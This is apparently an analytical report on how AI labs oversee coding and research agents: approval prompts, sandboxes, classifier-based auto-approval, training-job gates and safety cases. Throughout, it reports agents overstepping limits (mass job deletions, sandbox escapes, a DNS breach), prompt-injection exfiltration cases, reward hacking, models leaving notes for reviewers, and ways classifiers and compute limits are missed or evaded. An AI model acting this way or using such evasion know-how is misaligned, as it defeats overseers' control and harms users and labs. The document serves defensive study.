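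An approval prompt can't protect against anything that happens before it appears. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, an attacker added a settings file containing a startup command to a code repository. When a developer opened the repository to review it, the command ran because Claude Code read the settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading the settings.

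Prompts also work only if people keep reading them. In Anthropic's usage data, users approved about 93% of prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

However, the approval rate is poor evidence of fatigue. Suppose ten of 100,000 proposed actions are harmful. A perfectly careful reviewer who refused only those ten would approve 99.99% of the actions. Users who refuse 3% or 7% of prompts are probably refusing many actions that are merely unhelpful. Showing that users are careless requires knowing which prompts they should have refused.

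Anthropic tested this by paying 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

This is much better evidence of careless review, though engineers on a live training cluster may be more careful than the testers, who had no code of their own to lose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The decline over a session might also have causes other than fatigue, since testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

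Users' settings also suggest that many don't want to review each command. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules covered interpreters such as Python, like the rules that some Codex users at OpenAI wrote. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts turned off.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes Plan Mode, in which Claude lists its intended steps and the user edits or approves the whole plan before work starts. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Part of the gap may be because a plan contains more to disagree with. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. Supervising this way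 becomes harder when one person runs several agents.

### A sandbox in place of prompts

In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox where Claude Code can run commands without asking for approval. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits on each command and any program it starts. These can write only to the working directory and any other directories the user adds. Network traffic must go through a proxy outside the sandbox, which allows connections to approved addresses and prompts the user about new ones.

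Anthropic stresses that both limits are necessary. Without the network limit, an agent could read a secret key and send it out. Without the file limit, it could alter system files, escape from the sandbox and then use the network.

With sandboxing, permission prompts fell by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. The remaining prompts are requests to go beyond the sandbox, so each probably deserves more attention. The 84% figure doesn't measure how carefully people answer prompts.

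The sandbox takes work to maintain. Anthropic says that each new capability needs configuring and that tasks requiring network or host access break the isolation. This is a particular drawback on a training cluster, where an agent constantly needs to contact the scheduler and the storage system. A program outside the sandbox also decides whether to enforce the limits on each command, so a tired user can still approve a command that runs without them.

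### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to approve actions, instead of the user. Anthropic built it mainly for people who would otherwise turn off all approval prompts. It became the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, and version 2.1.283 extended this to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A repository's own settings cannot turn auto mode on or switch the checks off.

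Claude Code sorts each action into one of three tiers.

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run at once. So do commands that match a narrow rule written by the user. Auto mode ignores broad rules, such as one allowing every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, since the user can review them through version control.
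3. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, new sub-agents and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reviews it again, writing out its reasoning before deciding. It applies more than 20 blocking rules, then a short list of exceptions, then its interpretation of what the user asked for. The blocking rules cover mass deletion, disabling logs, searching for credentials and changing jobs that the agent did not create.

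Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The explanations might persuade the classifier to allow a bad action, and an attacker could hide instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. When Anthropic included the explanations and tool output, the classifier performed worse on overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. A separate filter scans tool output for hidden instructions and warns the agent about any it finds.

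In a case based on Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job". The agent listed the jobs on the cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. Auto mode blocks the deletion because the user never identified that job, which might belong to someone else. Its classifier cannot determine whose job it is because it does not receive the list. A scheduler that records each job's creator could settle the question.

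Sub-agents need extra checks because the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so any task looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks a task before the main agent hands it over, and reviews everything the sub-agent did once it finishes. If the classifier finds a problem in that review, Claude Code attaches a warning but still returns the results.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to stop and ask the user. If no user is present, the program ends. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

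Auto mode is also the default for Claude Code inside Anthropic. In one long session there, an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic chose this example, so it shows that auto mode can prevent a mass deletion but not how reliably it does.

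### What the error rates mean for 100,000 actions

Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for both stages together.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

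The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary work, but it is based on only 52 cases, and a standard 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise overwriting the repository's history.

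Suppose that agents propose 100,000 actions of the kind Anthropic tested, ten of them harmful. With both stages,

false alarms = 0.004 × 99,990 ≈ 400,

catches = 0.83 × 10 = 8.3,

misses = 0.17 × 10 = 1.7.

The table compares this with other ways of checking the same actions. The rows for human review use the refusal rates from the tester study.

| Method | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
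|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, both stages | 8.3 | 1.7 | 400 |
| Fast filter alone | 9.3 | 0.7 | 8,499 |
| Perfect human review | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Human review, as in the tester study | 1.4 | 8.6 | Unknown |
| Human review after 50 or more prompts | 0.5 | 9.5 | Unknown |

At ten seconds per action, a person would need about 278 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, to review all 100,000 actions. Perfect review is therefore unrealistic at this scale, and ten seconds would often be too little time to understand a long script.

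The second stage prevents about 8,100 false alarms and lets roughly one more harmful action through. That seems a good trade when someone can undo the damage. For a few irreversible commands, such as deleting a checkpoint, a laboratory might reasonably prefer to use only the fast filter, which is stricter.

Only about one in 49 blocked actions in this example is harmful. A person who had to review every block would soon have reason to stop reading them carefully. Auto mode avoids this by returning most blocks to the agent, but false alarms alone could still stop a long-running job. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent reaches the limit of 20 blocks after an average of 5,000 harmless actions.

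By the same arithmetic, false alarms alone would cause a block in about 10% of sessions if a typical session contained about 26 actions. This weakens Anthropic's evidence that auto mode is "doing real work", which is that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a block.

The tester study gives stronger evidence for auto mode over routine human review. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). Testers had refused only six of the commands it missed, so combining the two would have blocked 943. These commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an overeager action often looks like a sensible way to do what the user asked, so the 89% is not evidence that the earlier 17% miss rate has improved.

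Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task, and the comparison relies on a model's grading of the harm.

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks, so the improvement probably extends beyond the examples it had studied.

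None of these rates covers actions that skip the classifier. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary on besthub.dev, describes a stress test with ambiguous permissions. When the expected command was missing, agents often made the change by editing files. These edits accounted for 36.8% of the actions that changed something, and auto mode let them through by design. In an AI laboratory, the project folder may contain the training code or the grader. Version control lets a colleague undo a bad edit, but a training job may already have used it.

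### Limiting what an agent can reach

In May 2026 Anthropic argued that developers should limit what an agent can reach before trying to judge what it does. Training and classifiers change what an agent tends to do, while a sandbox or a missing credential limits what it can do. Any classifier will miss some harmful actions, and each miss can do more damage as agents gain access to more systems. A classifier that misses 17% of harmful actions has about a 16% chance (0.83¹⁰) of catching all of ten harmful actions, if its errors are independent.

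In Anthropic's internal phishing test, the malicious instructions were in the employee's own prompt, so a better classifier would probably not have helped. Anthropic therefore describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for the sandbox.

Firm limits can also fail. A proxy allowed Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, to send data only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's API. An attacker placed a file in a user's folder containing hidden instructions and the key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account, which the proxy allowed because the API was an approved address. Anthropic concluded that approving an address also approves everything an agent can do there, and changed the proxy to accept only the session's own token.

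This failure supports part of Anthropic's argument, because engineers could find the exact hole and close it. The classifier's misses are harder to fix. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to prevent mistakes about consent, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. However, a hole in a boundary lets every attack of that kind through until someone finds it.

A boundary also doesn't prevent unwanted actions that fall within an agent's permissions. An agent with permission to delete its own jobs may delete one that the user wanted to keep. A classifier that takes the user's request into account may catch this, so it remains useful inside a well-designed sandbox.

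### Willison's objection to auto mode

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that an 89% catch rate still lets through 11% of dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

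Willison gives the example of a software package with instructions for the agent to download model files before running the tests. The program that downloads the files is malicious and sends out all the data it can reach. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this.

Under the published rules, auto mode's exception for packages covers only those the project already lists as requirements, so the classifier might block the download as untrusted code. But the command looks like routine setup, and the classifier does not receive the instructions that recommended it. If the classifier allows the command, the malicious program can act without further review. A network limit could still stop it from sending the data out.

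Anthropic's main evidence on prompt injection is a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but even with permission checks off, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. Because the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, the test shows very little about how much protection auto mode adds.

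Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The testers caught few dangerous commands, so this advice probably works only if reviewers see few requests and have time to study them. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, which is close to Anthropic's position in May.

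### OpenAI's auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent Codex also uses a model to approve actions, but the model reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the file and network limits are the same as under manual approval, and only the reviewer changes. According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI's own staff must keep Codex in a sandboxed mode, and Codex must get approval for unfamiliar web domains.

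Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask the user about the other three, so the user faced three interruptions instead of 720.

In a sample from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. Some of those users may have approved carelessly, so the reviewer was not necessarily wrong about the other 0.9%. It also caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Anthropic's figure was 83%, but Anthropic used real cases, so the two figures are not enough to tell which system is better.

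Trajectory Labs' test provides a more direct comparison, although Anthropic paid for it. Attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with auto-review. Auto-review thus cut the success rate by more than two-thirds, a clearer benefit than the test could show for auto mode. OpenAI released a new version of auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the results may be out of date.

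Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands. They also say that auto-review should not count as protection against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check.

After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI tested auto-review on recordings of the agents' runs. In preliminary experiments, it "would have flagged most of the dangerous actions" in each run tested. In a blog post on the same day, OpenAI made the weaker claim that auto-review would have flagged "a multitude" of them. Neither account gives the number of runs or the rate of false alarms. OpenAI had not applied auto-review to the original runs, in which it reduced safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability.

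A recording cannot show what an agent would have done after a refusal. These agents rarely gave up, so they might have looked for another way out, though repeated refusals would have ended some runs. Catching most dangerous actions might also not have been enough, because the agents shared what they learned.

It is also unclear which actions the reviewer would have checked in July. The agents escaped through a package server they had permission to contact. In Codex, a request to a permitted server would not normally go to the reviewer, because it needs no extra permission. If OpenAI showed the reviewer every action in the recordings, the test covered more actions than the reviewer checks in Codex.

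## Approval before training: Anthropic's reinforcement-learning environments

When a reviewer checks an agent's actions one at a time, launching a training job appears as a single command to the scheduler. The agent may well have permission to send that command, and the job may run without problems. Any harm would be in the finished model, and it may not show until weeks later, when thousands of agents are running on that model. To prevent such harm, a laboratory has to review what goes into the job before it starts.

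### How an agent can shape a successor

A training job turns one set of weights into another:

*θ*₁ = Train(*θ*₀, code, data, grader, settings),

where *θ*₀ is the starting checkpoint and *θ*₁ the result. Read-only storage protects *θ*₀. An agent doing ordinary research edits the other four inputs all the time, and each of them can change the successor.

The grader has the most direct effect in reinforcement learning, because training follows its scores. For example, if a grader awards a point whenever a program passes its tests, and the model can earn that point by deleting the tests that fail, training will make the model delete tests more often. Researchers call this reward hacking. An honest mistake in the grader can cause it, and an agent would need permission to edit only one file to cause it deliberately.

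A model that writes or edits training data could also try to poison its successor, though this would be slower. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, which assesses Claude Opus 4.6, considers this risk. The company thinks poisoning would be fairly hard because the model would have to insert enough examples to have an effect while keeping each one subtle, and a single transcript could not hold enough of them. Anthropic automatically filters much but not all of its training data, and staff spot-check it by hand. The company rates this review a "moderate" safeguard and gives a "strong" rating only to its judgement that the model has no inclination to poison anything. Requiring approval before data are used in training would add protection in case that judgement is wrong.

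Mistakes in training settings can also do damage. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and laboratories read this text for signs of bad intentions. If the grader scores the reasoning as well as the answer, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good and hides what it is doing. Anthropic tries hard to avoid grading the reasoning, but found that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its runs to do so. OpenAI made the same mistake in training some of its recent models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which found the incidents less worrying than they might have been. OpenAI still expects enough training of this kind to make reasoning harder to monitor, and says in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally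 grading CoT during RL* that it is working on better internal processes to prevent accidental grading.

### The freeze of April 2026

By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing reinforcement-learning environments faster than it could vet them. It had been building checks since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose reward hacking it noticed only late in training. An automated system now reviewed every environment before and during training runs, but a person had to rule on each one it flagged, and flaws were turning up faster than people could fix them or filter them out.

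In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software, and rewards and environments now have to follow an agreed specification, with safeguards against accidentally grading the chain of thought. During the pause, the employees responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to be certified again before using it in another training run.

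During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix. The problems also included broken tasks and faulty configuration, so the figure does not measure cheating alone. These environments were already in use, which suggests that the earlier review had missed many problems. Anthropic does not say how many of the flagged environments were written by agents, so the case is better evidence about what happens when there are too many environments to review properly than about what agents do on purpose.

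In some cases the automated system correctly flagged a flawed environment, but a human reviewer dismissed the flag as a false positive, so the environment stayed in training longer than it should have. Anthropic does not say how often this happened. For illustration, suppose that 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed and the system flags 90 of them. If reviewers wrongly dismiss one in five of those flags, 18 flawed environments stay in training, along with the 10 that the system missed. Reviewers' mistakes would then account for nearly two-thirds of the flawed environments that remain.

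Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It could also require a second person to agree, since dismissing a flag means training on an environment that one reviewer considers unsafe, and a single person can currently be enough to make that decision. The need for speed is understandable, though, because so many of the flags come from sound environments.

To find out what a weaker gate might have allowed, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that models had hacked in training or that reviewers had found hackable. It then tested the model in simulated scenarios, some based on the Hugging Face break-in. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it repeatedly tried to get around monitoring to cheat on a task. The same model behaved better before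 this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

This is good evidence that flawed environments can cause serious misbehaviour, since the comparison with the earlier version of the model isolates the effect of the training. It is weaker evidence about how many flaws it takes, because the 80 environments were chosen for their defects, whereas a production run would mix such environments with many more sound ones. Another model also simulated the result of every tool call, which may have made the scenarios less convincing than a real network. Anthropic suspects that flaws it failed to remove contributed to its own models' break-ins during outside evaluations, but calls this a hypothesis.

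After those incidents became known in July, Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks and added a classifier to detect escape attempts. At the end of August, some of these environments were still awaiting manual review. This restriction is narrower than the April freeze because it holds back only the environments that could do the most harm.

### The steps of a full gate

Certifying an environment covers only part of a training job. A gate for the whole job could work as follows.

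1. **Proposal.** A researcher or agent submits a complete configuration. It lists the code, data, grader, starting checkpoint and settings, the computing time, and the directory for the results. It identifies each file by its content hash, not its name. If the grader is itself a model, the configuration names that model's checkpoint too.
2. **Review.** Another party checks each part. For the grader, this could include running it on wrong answers, on empty ones and on an answer that tampers with the tests, to see whether any of them earns points.
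3. **Signature.** If the reviewer approves, a separate service computes one hash over the entire configuration and signs it, so any later change voids the approval.
4. **Admission.** The scheduler recomputes the hash, checks the signature and starts the job only if both match. Neither the proposer nor the reviewer can start a job that the scheduler refuses.
5. **Monitoring.** A separate system watches the run and can stop it.
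6. **Release.** The new checkpoint stays in a restricted directory until someone other than the proposer decides that other people or services may load it.

The two companies say that they use parts of this. "Design only" marks a step that the company has not said it uses.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Environments follow a set specification | Research jobs in which models act as agents need a safety case |
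| Review | People review shared code; repaired environments need certification | The safety case needs approval |
| Signature over the whole configuration | Design only | Design only |
| Admission | Uncertified repairs stay out of training runs; the scheduler check is design only | Model requests need a valid job ID; the scheduler check is design only |
| Monitoring | Classifiers in higher-risk environments | Monitors on all frontier reinforcement-learning runs |
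| Release | Alignment audit before wide use | Safety review before internal use and again before public release |

Anthropic's code review can miss code that agents run. People review all code before it enters the shared codebases, and a Claude model also reviews it but cannot block it. According to Anthropic, this review covers most of the code used directly in model development but only some research code, which staff merge into those codebases less consistently. A researcher's agent often works in a private copy of a script, and if it can launch a job from that copy, the job bypasses this review. A check in the scheduler would apply wherever the code came from.

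OpenAI announced the closest thing to a working admission check in November 2026. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a central service called Control Room, which issues an ID to each job when a researcher starts it. The job has to attach this ID to every request it makes to a model. Before answering, the inference engine looks the ID up in Control Room to confirm that the job still has permission to run. If a monitor has ordered a stop, the engine rejects the request. OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because research code is scattered and changes constantly, while every request must pass through one of a few paths in the engine.

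If Control Room fails, all requests fail. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this rule already applied to frontier research and would extend to other work within days. OpenAI also checks continuously for models running outside the system. A stop can take up to 35 seconds because the engine stores recent permissions to save time. If 1,000 agents each took an action every ten seconds, they could take about 3,500 more actions after someone decided to stop them, which is why OpenAI wants to eliminate the delay.

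Control Room seems better suited to reinforcement learning than to other kinds of training. A reinforcement-learning run has to keep requesting answers from the model, so Control Room can stop it by refusing those requests. A job that fine-tunes a model on a fixed set of examples can run without sending the engine any requests, so an agent that could read a checkpoint and use some processors might train a small modified successor without Control Room being able to refuse anything. A valid ID also shows only that somebody registered the job. The laboratory would need something like the signed hash to show that the job's code and grader are the ones that reviewers approved.

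Approval before training cannot rule out every later problem. On 20 September a research model in training at OpenAI used a mistake in the setup of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to get limited internet access. A review of the job's code and grader would probably have missed the mistake, because it was in the network. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

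If a monitor's verdict affects the model's score during training, the model may learn to avoid detection and keep misbehaving, a risk that doesn't arise when monitoring ordinary work. Anthropic therefore modified the classifier in its training environments.

### Whether two copies of a model are two parties

A laboratory with thousands of agents will be tempted to let one agent write a change and another approve it. Copies of a model can make the same mistake without colluding, so the more correlated their failures are, the less useful that approval is.

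Suppose that the writer overlooks a certain kind of flaw with probability *p*, and so does the reviewer. If the correlation between their failures is *ρ*, the probability that both overlook it is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.1 and independent failures, a flaw gets past both 1% of the time. This rises to 5.5% with a correlation of 0.5 and to 10% with a correlation of 1, at which point the reviewer adds no protection.

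Anthropic's published tests do not measure this correlation, but they show that a Claude model does not simply approve whatever another Claude model produces. The company tested a supervisor, based on Claude Opus 4.5, that reads records of coding agents' work and looks for misaligned actions. It caught all 37 attacks in a simple set generated with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 91% of 187 subtler synthetic ones. However, 37 successes are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 8%, and the attacks came from an older, weaker model. A model reviewing the work of its own copy has a harder job, because the remaining flaws are ones that an equally capable model with the same training failed to notice. The tests also did not measure self-preference, a reviewer's tendency to favour work that resembles its own.

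Some of Anthropic's training experience is more worrying. The company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training in February because of behaviour that included writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model also added excessive disclaimers to its answers to collect a reward meant for honesty. A model reviewer that reads code comments is the audience for such notes. Anthropic also trained Opus 4.6 partly on scores from model judges, although it says it did not train the model to look good to the monitors and code reviewers the company relies on. Learning what one judge rewards could still teach a model something about what similar judges will accept.

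On this evidence, two copies provide two checks but only one party. A laboratory can make the second check more independent in several ways:

- The gate, not the writer, should start the reviewer and give it fixed instructions. A writer that starts its own reviewer also chooses what the reviewer is told.
- The reviewer can work without the writer's comments and explanations, much as auto mode's classifier does.
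- A different model can review. Anthropic's code reviewer ran on Opus 4.5 at a time when staff mostly used Opus 4.6, which probably helps a little, though the two are closely related. A model from another developer should help more.
- Ordinary programs can do some of the checking. A test that feeds wrong answers to a grader has no blind spots in common with any model, though somebody has to choose the wrong answers.

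The launcher is the easiest role to separate. It only has to compare a hash and a signature, so it can be a small program with no model in it.

### Automated review and human sign-off

The main argument for automated review is that it can cover more code. To look for environments that might encourage a model to seek power, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 its whole training codebase and had it rate each reinforcement-learning environment from 0 to 100. No environment scored above 18, though the rating failed to run for a small minority. A team of people would have needed far longer to read the same code. Automated review also avoids lapses caused by boredom, and people at Anthropic sometimes overruled automated reviewers that were right.

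The same example shows why an AI reviewer's approval should not be final. A Claude model judged the environments that trained the next Claude, and Anthropic relies on such ratings partly because staff had spent dozens of hours checking the outputs of its evaluator models. Some ratings also failed to complete. A gate has to treat these failures as refusals, or an environment that crashes the reviewer will get in more easily than one that the reviewer rates poorly.

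A colleague may know things that are not in the configuration, such as that nobody asked for this run or that the team abandoned this grader last year for good reasons. A person can also be held responsible for a bad approval. But people who have to approve many requests review them poorly, as the tests of Claude Code's prompts showed.

It therefore seems best to have automated reviewers check every job, with the power to block any of them, and to require a person's approval as well for only the few jobs that could do the most harm. If people approve large runs merely because the automated review found nothing, the laboratory uses their time without gaining a second check.

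### Thresholds, and the learning-rate task

Whether a training job needs a person's approval depends partly on its size. In August OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until smaller runs had provided evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. Starting with small runs is sensible because stopping one wastes less compute and the models are usually less capable. This approach works less well for behaviour that only appears at full scale.

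Anthropic has published two numerical thresholds for deciding whether its risk assessment still applies. A new model needs further review if it had at least five times as many reinforcement-learning episodes as its predecessor, or if its pretraining brought gains equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute. A small fine-tuning "patch" may be exempt from a new alignment audit if it uses less than 5% of the original model's fine-tuning compute and there is good reason to expect no substantial change in behaviour. Anthropic includes the second condition because small amounts of fine-tuning can significantly affect alignment.

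A workable gate therefore needs both a size limit and rules about content. Suppose an agent and its sub-agents may use 200 GPU-hours a week without approval if they use approved code, data and graders and nobody else loads the result. The three learning-rate jobs use a total of 144 GPU-hours and change one setting within an approved list, so they start without waiting for approval.

| Request | GPU-hours | Approval needed |
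|---|---|---|
| Three listed learning rates, everything else unchanged | 144 | None |
| The same test after the agent repairs the training script | 144 | Automated review of the repair |
| The same test with a grader that the agent wrote | 144 | Automated review and a person |
| A full run at the best rate, on 512 GPUs for ten days | 122,880 | Automated review, a person and a safety case |
| Letting colleagues' agents use one of the test models | None | A person outside the project |

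The budget has to apply to all of the agent's jobs together, as in the broker's policy. After the test, the agent might continue the best run from its last checkpoint for another 48 GPU-hours, bringing the week's total to 192. A second continuation would bring the total to 240, so the scheduler would hold that job for approval.

Counting by agent still leaves a way around the limit. Ten agents could take turns, each adding 48 GPU-hours to the checkpoint that the previous agent had saved. None would come near its own budget, but the final model would have received 480 GPU-hours of training. To catch this, the scheduler also has to add up the training behind each checkpoint:

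*L*(checkpoint) = *c* + *L*(parent),

where *c* is the computing time of the latest job and *L* is zero for any checkpoint that has passed the full gate. The signed records that name each checkpoint's parent would supply the chain. The agents need not intend to evade anything for this count to be useful, since ten agents that share a task could easily divide the work this way.

### Safety cases before training continues

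On 28 September, during the halt that followed the DNS breach, OpenAI proposed a stricter condition for the largest runs. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that no frontier reinforcement-learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

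OpenAI's proposal applies this argument about deployment to the earlier stage of training. The word "continues" also matters because reinforcement learning changes the model throughout the run, so the model reviewers approved at the start is not the one that exists two weeks later. A laboratory could require a new review at set checkpoints, with fresh evidence about reward hacking and attempts to escape.

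OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

By November, Control Room required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. With that many jobs, most of the cases are presumably short or shared by many similar experiments. This need not be a problem if each case states clearly which experiments it covers. A vague case could amount to standing access, letting an agent start job after job under an approval given for a different purpose.

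The value of a safety case also depends on who approves it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. These bodies are separate from the researchers who propose a run, but they belong to an organisation that wants the run to succeed.

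### Outside assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. One of them, METR, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. According to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR will be able to sample checkpoints from the run, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and the monitoring records. It sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors but have not yet settled its scope.

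Another of the four, Apollo Research, will spend four months examining related claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. To check that claim, it will see selected training data and records of interventions in training. This is close to an outside check on an environment gate. Transluce will assess OpenAI's alignment evaluations and see documents from its safety cases. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

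OpenAI links the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Critics compare the agreements with the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators in September. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges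 that METR's assignment is "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

The criticism most relevant to approval gates comes from thezvi, who notes that none of the four assignments is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR may find misbehaviour in one very large run, which would be valuable, but it could do so without learning whether smaller jobs ran without an approved safety case or under one written for something else. Finding that out would require comparing Control Room's records with the scheduler's. This audit would be fairly routine and need much less access to confidential research than the assessments OpenAI has agreed to.

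### A proposed threshold for the whole industry

At the start of December, OpenAI was arguing for a requirement that would apply to every developer. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set level of capability. The criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

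OpenAI wants to base the levels mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each successive piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among eight equally likely continuations. The measure has one advantage over a compute threshold, in that it registers gains from more efficient training. But developers divide text into pieces differently, which makes their scores hard to compare, and outsiders cannot verify the values that OpenAI has published.

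A more serious weakness for this purpose is that OpenAI would measure the base model, before reinforcement learning begins. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that OpenAI's own figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress in between came from later stages of training. A gate that relied on perplexity alone would have let all of that later training through without review, including every environment and grader. OpenAI proposes to combine perplexity with other evaluations, and a gate for reinforcement learning would have to rely mainly on those.

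## What the restrictions cost in agent productivity

No AI laboratory appears to have published a controlled comparison of research agents under tight and loose permissions. OpenAI and Anthropic have published before-and-after figures, surveys and staff statements, but most of these measure something other than the effect of permissions. The Progent experiments showed little difference between agents with and without a policy, but most of the tasks were in areas such as banking and office work.

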